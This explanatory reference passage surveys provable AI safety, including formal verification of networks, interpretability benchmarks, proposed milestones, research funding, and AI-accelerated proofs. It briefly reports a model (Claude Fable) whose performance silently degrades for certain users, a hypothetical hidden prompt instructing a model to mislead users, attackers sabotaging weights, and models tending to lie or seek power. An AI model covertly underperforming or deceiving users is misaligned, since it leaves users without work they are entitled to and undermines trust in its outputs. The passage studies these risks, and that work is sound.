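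Anthropic began this work for security reasons. Its *Previous goals* page describes sophisticated attackers who might modify a model after training, either to sabotage the company's work or to make the model serve their own ends. By October 2026, Anthropic had a prototype that runs on its production systems and checks that outputs come from a specific set of weights. It had also begun to sign all of its internal token traffic, which exposed one harmless glitch. A signature takes much less computation than a cryptographic proof, but it shows only that the text has not changed since someone with the key signed it. Anthropic now calls the project "inference verification" because it thinks proof is only one of several ways to protect the integrity of its models' output.

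The weights are also only part of the system a user interacts with. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* discusses Claude Fable, whose system card Anthropic published in June 2026. Fable's performance would silently get worse if a separate classifier detected that someone was using it to develop frontier language models. A theorem about Fable's weights would not have covered the classifier. Committing to the whole configuration, as *FlashProve-Next* proposes for hidden prompts, would show users that the provider had not secretly changed it. But the commitment doesn't reveal the hidden prompt, so a provider could commit to a prompt instructing the model to mislead users and still supply a valid proof with every answer.

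## What milestones and how much research would the goal need?

Tegmark and Omohundro's 2023 paper ends with a list of problems whose solution would help make AI provably safe. Five concern programs and trained networks: automating formal verification, building benchmarks for it, verifying programs that involve chance, automating interpretability, and building interpretability benchmarks with known answers. By December 2026, AI had come close to solving the first. The two interpretability problems were still mostly open, and until they are solved, it is hard to turn an understanding of networks into a guarantee.

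### The challenge problems three years later

In 2023 the main evidence that AI could learn to verify programs came from pure mathematics, where it could already prove 82.6% of the theorems in Metamath's library. AI has since written proofs about a small operating-system kernel and about Signal's encryption code. Tolmach and Klaus describe how Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, used a couple of short prompts to have Claude Opus 5.5 formalise some of the company's software, which led to 16 sets of corrections. They agree that the bugs were real, but point out that finding bugs doesn't show that the rest of the code is correct. People usually still have to choose what to prove.

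For some tasks, a program can generate the theorem to be proved. *lf-lean*, by Theorem, the company that worked with Anthropic on its software proofs, describes translating an introductory textbook from the proof assistant Rocq into Lean. A tool reads the original and generates a theorem that any valid translation must satisfy. AI then produced verified translations of 97% of the book's 1,276 statements. A similar tool could help with extracting programs from networks by generating the requirement that the new program give the same outputs as the network. A proof would then establish that the program reproduces the network's outputs, including its errors.

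The second problem was to build a large database of correct programs with their specifications and proofs. Mathematics already had similar collections, with over 23,000 theorems in Metamath and over 100,000 in Lean. *VeruSAGE* (Yang, Neamtu and colleagues, 2025) assembled 849 proof tasks from eight systems that people had already verified with Verus, a tool for proving Rust programs correct. That is enough to compare AI models but not much to train them on. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, May 2026) still named scarce data as a main reason why language models find verification hard. Tan trained models by rewarding them when Dafny accepted their work, which requires tasks but no finished proofs. AI-written proofs could also fill the gap, since those for open-source libraries alone run to 180 million lines. But nearly all of these concern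 the same kind of property, so a model would learn little from them about what else is worth specifying.

Programs that involve chance need a different kind of theorem. Suppose a program sends a message up to three times, and each attempt fails with probability 0.1. If the failures are independent, the message is lost with probability

0.1³ = 0.001

and a verifier should be able to prove that the probability never exceeds that limit. Tegmark and Omohundro wanted such proofs for systems that learn. They also wanted proofs that a system had learned correctly from specified data. Researchers have some of the pieces. Compact proofs limit how often a tiny network makes mistakes, and provable inference can show, within a tolerance, that a response came from particular weights. Neither shows that a developer trained the weights on the data it declared, and no one has a useful proved limit on how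 often a large language model fails.

Researchers have made good progress in automating descriptions of what networks represent, but little in automatically extracting the algorithms they learn. In April 2025, Amodei wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, and was using AI to label them. But he thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts, in which case 30 million is at most 3% of them. Researchers were still finding circuits by hand, and he expected a model to have millions of them. Natural language autoencoders can now describe activations without researchers listing the features first. But solving the 2023 problem requires tools that automatically recover the algorithms a network has learned, which MIPS has done for about half of a set of very small networks.

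Benchmarks with known answers matter because a wrong explanation can pass several sensible tests. Neel Nanda gave the podcaster Robert Wiblin an example in July 2025. Researchers had edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edit added a new fact so strongly that it overrode others, and the old fact was probably still there. It looked like a replacement because the model gave directions to Rome when asked how to get to the tower. But the model also answered "Rome" when a user mentioned the tower and then asked where Barack Obama was born.

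Several small test collections with known answers now exist, including the 62 tasks used to test MIPS and models with planted secrets. None is the large database that Tegmark and Omohundro described, which would pair verified programs with networks trained to do the same job. Their design also needs to change because AI is now so good at programming. It would let researchers see the training data, but a current model that saw thousands of lists before and after sorting could write a sorting program without examining the network. One remedy is to score the recovered program on whether it reproduces the network's mistakes. If the network sorts 99.9% of lists correctly, a textbook program would match it on those lists, while a program extracted from the network would also make the same errors on the remaining 0.1%.

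### Milestones with a test for each

The milestones below have clear finishing points, unlike most of the challenge problems, which are directions for research. The milestones' order and tests are original to this reference.

| Milestone | Test for having reached it |
|---|---|
| 1. A useful bound for a multi-layer model with standard components | A checked proof about a trained transformer with at least two layers, ordinary attention and neurons. It covers every input the task allows, too many to run, and closes at least half the gap between guessing and the model's measured accuracy. |
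| 2. A useful bound for one behaviour of a small language model | The same standard, for a model trained on ordinary text. The proof accounts for the whole model, and the surrounding text can vary freely. |
| 3. A guarantee outside the training distribution | Someone independent of the developers names a set of inputs unlike the training data. A checked proof shows that the model behaves correctly on every one. |
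| 4. A safety property of a deployed general-purpose model | A checked proof covers the configuration the public uses. A simple output filter could not enforce the property, and outside experts have reviewed the specification and assumptions. |

For the first two, let *a* be the model's measured accuracy, *g* the accuracy of the best fixed guess and *b* the proved bound. The test requires

(*b* − *g*)/(*a* − *g*) ≥ ½

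The networks that find the largest of 20 numbers have a measured accuracy of about 99.5% and a proved bound of 88.4%. Always answering 63, the highest possible number, would be right 27% of the time, so their score is about 0.85, above a half. They fail the first test only because they have a single layer and no neurons. For deeper models, the crosscoder method has given bounds within individual layers of neurons but not for a whole model. Neural network verifiers have proved properties of transformers with two or three layers, but only for slight changes to particular images.

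A language model makes the task harder because most of what it has learned has nothing to do with the behaviour in question. One such behaviour is closing a quotation with the matching mark. A text with 20 freely chosen words from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about 10^94 versions, and some might activate another circuit that disturbs the answer. The proof has to bound the combined effect of all those other circuits. Choosing between the two marks at random gives 50% accuracy, so a model with 98% accuracy would need a proved lower bound of at least 74%, halfway between the two. A weight-sparse or bilinear model trained on ordinary text would count, and using one seems the most likely way to pass.

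An average over the training distribution says little about unfamiliar inputs. Suppose a model fails with probability at most *p* on inputs drawn from *D*, and users draw their inputs from another distribution, *Q*. If no input is more than *r* times as common under *Q* as under *D*, then

probability of failure under *Q* ≤ *r* × *p*

With *p* at 0.1% and *r* at 10, the limit is 1%. With *r* at 1,000, it is 100%, which guarantees nothing, and if *Q* includes inputs that never occur under *D*, no such *r* exists. The third milestone therefore requires a proof about every input in the new set. MIPS's binary adder meets this standard after extraction because the proof covers numbers of any length, but the adder performs a known algorithm. A learned behaviour may not extend to the new inputs. For example, OpenAI's sparse model fails to close long nested lists correctly, so the developers would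 have to change the model before anyone could prove that it succeeds.

The condition about filters keeps the fourth milestone from being too easy. If an assistant has a password in its hidden instructions, a small verified program could block every response that contains it, whatever the model is like. But the model could still spell the password backwards or give hints, and "does not reveal the password in any form a reader could use" is a very difficult specification. The milestone also excludes small controllers, because a network with five inputs that helps an aircraft avoid collisions could have a proved safety property long before a language model passes even the first test.

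Someone could also pass the tests out of order. A developer who managed to replace a general-purpose model with verified code could go straight to the last test.

### How large is the effort?

In their 2023 paper, Tegmark and Omohundro called the AI safety effort "absurdly small". They cited an estimate that the world would spend less than $150 million on AI safety research that year, compared with $63 billion on cosmetic surgery. By another estimate, about one in a thousand AI researchers worked on safety. These figures are out of date, and more recent ones cover only parts of the field.

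Nanda told Wiblin in July 2025 that mechanistic interpretability had grown from a handful of people five years earlier to "a couple of hundred people". Very few of them work on proofs, and most study how to diagnose models. Nanda's team at Google DeepMind has given up on complete reverse-engineering. He also said that we shouldn't expect any field of safety research to provide certainty that a model is not deceptive, and he favours combining several imperfect safeguards.

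The same few names recur in formal verification for AI. Anthropic's October 2026 work on open-source libraries has 15 authors, including Gross and Agrawal from the first compact-proofs project and Zeldovich from the xv6 project. Some of the few experts in proofs about neural networks have therefore worked on proofs about ordinary software, where results come faster. The 2026 verifier competition, which had 13 tools, also suggests that the field is small.

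The largest public programme described so far is Britain's Safeguarded AI, which has £59 million, or about £15 million a year from early 2024 to the end of 2027. Much of its remaining work concerns cybersecurity rather than trained networks. Private spending is harder to count. Amodei said in 2025 that Anthropic was "doubling down" on interpretability and investing in start-ups that work on it, but he gave no sum in his essay. He also urged Google DeepMind and OpenAI to put more resources into interpretability and asked neuroscientists to consider joining the field.

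Not everyone agrees that extra safety funding should prioritize interpretability. Nanda thinks it is probably too popular relative to other alignment research, though he says the field still needs people. His view is mostly about diagnosis. The argument for spending more on proofs about networks is different, because so few people work on them that even a few more teams would be a large increase. But those teams might not bring the fourth milestone much closer, since nobody knows what most of them should do to reach it.

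### What AI labour has done for mathematics

Two projects in 2026 changed what a small team can attempt. Mathematicians had expected that writing Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in a form a computer could check would take several years. SiliconANGLE reports that an internal Anthropic model did it in 11 days. Several dozen agents worked with limited high-level guidance, proved at least 29,500 intermediate theorems and produced 6 billion tokens. That is about 460 tokens for each line of the finished proof, so most of the output was probably reasoning and failed attempts. Anthropic's first attempt failed. The company succeeded once it gave Claude Prove2Me, an open-source tool that helps agents work out the best next step in a long task.

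The other project, which was much larger, formalized the classification of finite simple groups, a list of the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which fills some 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. In *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), Axiom describes how its staff directed dozens of agents to produce a formal version, with about 43.1 million lines of Lean, in 24 days. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, lists 31 contributors, four of them core. If all 31 had worked every day, the project would have taken 744 person-days, or about two years of one person's time.

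In both cases, people had already found the proof. Axiom's agents started with a blueprint that divided the classification into about a hundred milestones, and Lean could check each piece as soon as an agent finished it. The team did discover a problem in a published argument for one important step, the Unbalanced Group Theorem, and proved the theorem by another route, but everyone already knew what the theorem was and had good reason to believe it was true. Researchers who want to prove that a language model is honest have neither a blueprint nor an agreed statement of the theorem.

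METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures progress by time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the best public models at up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers, with time horizons doubling about every 3.6 months on METR's largely software tasks. If that continued, the number of months until models could handle a task of *H* hours would be

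3.6 × log₂(*H*/27)

A task that takes a person two working years, or about 4,000 hours, is a little over seven doublings away. Those doublings would take 26 months, until January 2029.

AI finished the formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 2026, though it would have taken people far longer than 27 hours. The time horizon applies to a single task, and agents can do a much bigger job if it splits into small tasks that a checker can verify. The January 2029 date is too late for such jobs, but it may be far too early for a problem where no one can tell whether a step was right until the whole thing works.

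METR also tested research judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can use automatic checks to train models in coding and mathematics, but rewarding a good choice of research direction is harder because success is ill-defined or takes a long time to confirm. Deciding what "harm" should mean in a specification is more like designing an evaluation than proving a lemma.

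### Which milestones are mainly proof search?

Let *f* be the share of a project's work that AI can speed up, and *s* the factor by which it does so. The project then takes

(1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*

of the time it would have taken without AI. Suppose *s* is 100. If AI speeds up half of the work, a ten-year project still takes about five years. If it speeds up 90%, the same project takes about 13 months. Making the AI even faster would hardly change either figure, because nearly all of the remaining time goes on work that AI doesn't speed up.

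The first milestone is well suited to AI labour. People have had to devise a separate bounding computation for each kind of network, and agents could try thousands. Running each candidate on the weights gives a bound and a number of steps, so a program can rank the candidates without human judgement. A proof checker can confirm the general argument that the bound never overstates accuracy. A given network may have no short proof, so agents could also train many versions of it and keep those with the tightest bounds. Stopping worst-case errors from compounding over several layers may need a new idea.

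The second milestone has the same advantages and needs much more of the same work. It may also need a new idea, depending on how much the circuits in a small language model interfere with each other. If each pair interferes in its own way, the proof may grow almost as fast as the number of pairs. If a few general facts limit most of the interference, agents could prove those facts once and apply them throughout the model.

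Proof search helps with the third milestone only after someone has a model for which the theorem is true. Agents can look for counterexamples, retrain the model and try again, and a checker can assess each attempt. That may be enough for a formal task such as closing brackets, but for most uses of language someone would also have to define the right answer on inputs that nobody collected or labelled.

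The fourth milestone depends most on new ideas, from people or from AI. Some of the work is proof search, such as verifying the code that surrounds the model. The main obstacle is the specification, and nobody has a test that an agent could use to check whether a specification is good. AI could still help by suggesting cases that a draft specification handles incorrectly, which people can usually recognise when they see them. Any estimate of the person-years for this milestone would be guesswork, because nobody has listed the steps it requires.

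### Will guarantees arrive before very capable AI?

In April 2025, Amodei set Anthropic the goal of getting interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He compared this to an MRI scan that would reveal a model's tendencies to lie, seek power or give in to attempts to bypass safeguards. The goal was much more ambitious than his forecast, which was that he would bet strongly on interpretability reaching this point within 5 to 10 years if it continued on its trajectory at the time.

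With 2027 less than a month away, Anthropic had not reached the target. The monitors that Lindsey described, for example, were not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The next year could still bring a large improvement, but it would be hard to tell whether Anthropic had met the target, because nobody can count undiscovered problems. Success would also fall well short of a guarantee, since even a scan that detected 90% of dangerous models would miss one in ten.

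Amodei thought AI might amount to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" by 2026 or 2027. He wanted export controls on chips to give democracies a lead of one or two years, and they could use part of it to make interpretability more reliable. On his own figures, that would not be enough, because a two-year delay would move powerful AI only to 2028 or 2029, while his estimate of 5 to 10 years for reliable interpretability ends between 2030 and 2035. The plan works only if interpretability also speeds up, or if a partly reliable scan is good enough.

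AI labour is speeding up AI development as well as interpretability. The central finding of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), as summarised in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), is that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI's contribution to research probably accounts for most of the increase. The estimate is hard for outsiders to assess because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative. Researchers at both organisations were also very uncertain how to interpret that evidence.

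Suppose guarantees need 20 years of research at the old pace and very capable AI needs four. If AI doubles the speed of both, guarantees take ten years and very capable AI takes two, so guarantees still arrive eight years later, down from 16. For guarantees to arrive first, research on them would have to speed up more than five times as much as research on capabilities. That is conceivable for the first two milestones, where a machine can check every attempt, but much harder to believe for a milestone held up by specifications.

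This is the main argument for slowing AI down. Mowshowitz, who thinks such rapid progress would probably kill everyone, writes that governments could stop the laboratories or the laboratories could choose to stop. Tegmark and Omohundro would require a proof of safety before anyone deployed a potentially harmful AI, much as a drug company must satisfy a regulator before selling a drug. They expect the rule to attract investment as well as cause delay, just as drug regulation is why companies invest so heavily in clinical trials. They also think even an enormous cost could be worth paying, and ask whether human survival is worth $1 trillion or $50 trillion to a world that produced about $105 trillion in 2023.

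Amodei replies that the forces driving AI progress are too powerful to stop, but that we can still steer it. He says that if the United States and China reach powerful AI at the same time, competition will make any slowdown essentially impossible. He also thinks it is too early to require companies to scan their models, since it isn't clear what a law should require. That objection applies even more to a law requiring proofs, because nobody can yet specify which theorem an AI company should prove about a general-purpose model, the way regulators can specify which trials a drug company should run. Strictly enforcing such a law would therefore halt the deployment of general-purpose models for an unknown length of time.

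A slowdown could also delay the guarantees if they depend on more capable AI. This matters less for the first two milestones, because existing models can already write millions of lines of proof and would remain available during a pause in training stronger ones. If the last milestone needs better judgement than today's models have, a pause would leave it to people, who might need many years. A slowdown meant to last until guarantees exist would need a way to measure the research's progress, and a rule could tie its length to results such as the first two milestones. Governments could also start by requiring proofs only where someone can already write the specification, as for software that controls laboratory equipment or protects a model's weights from theft.
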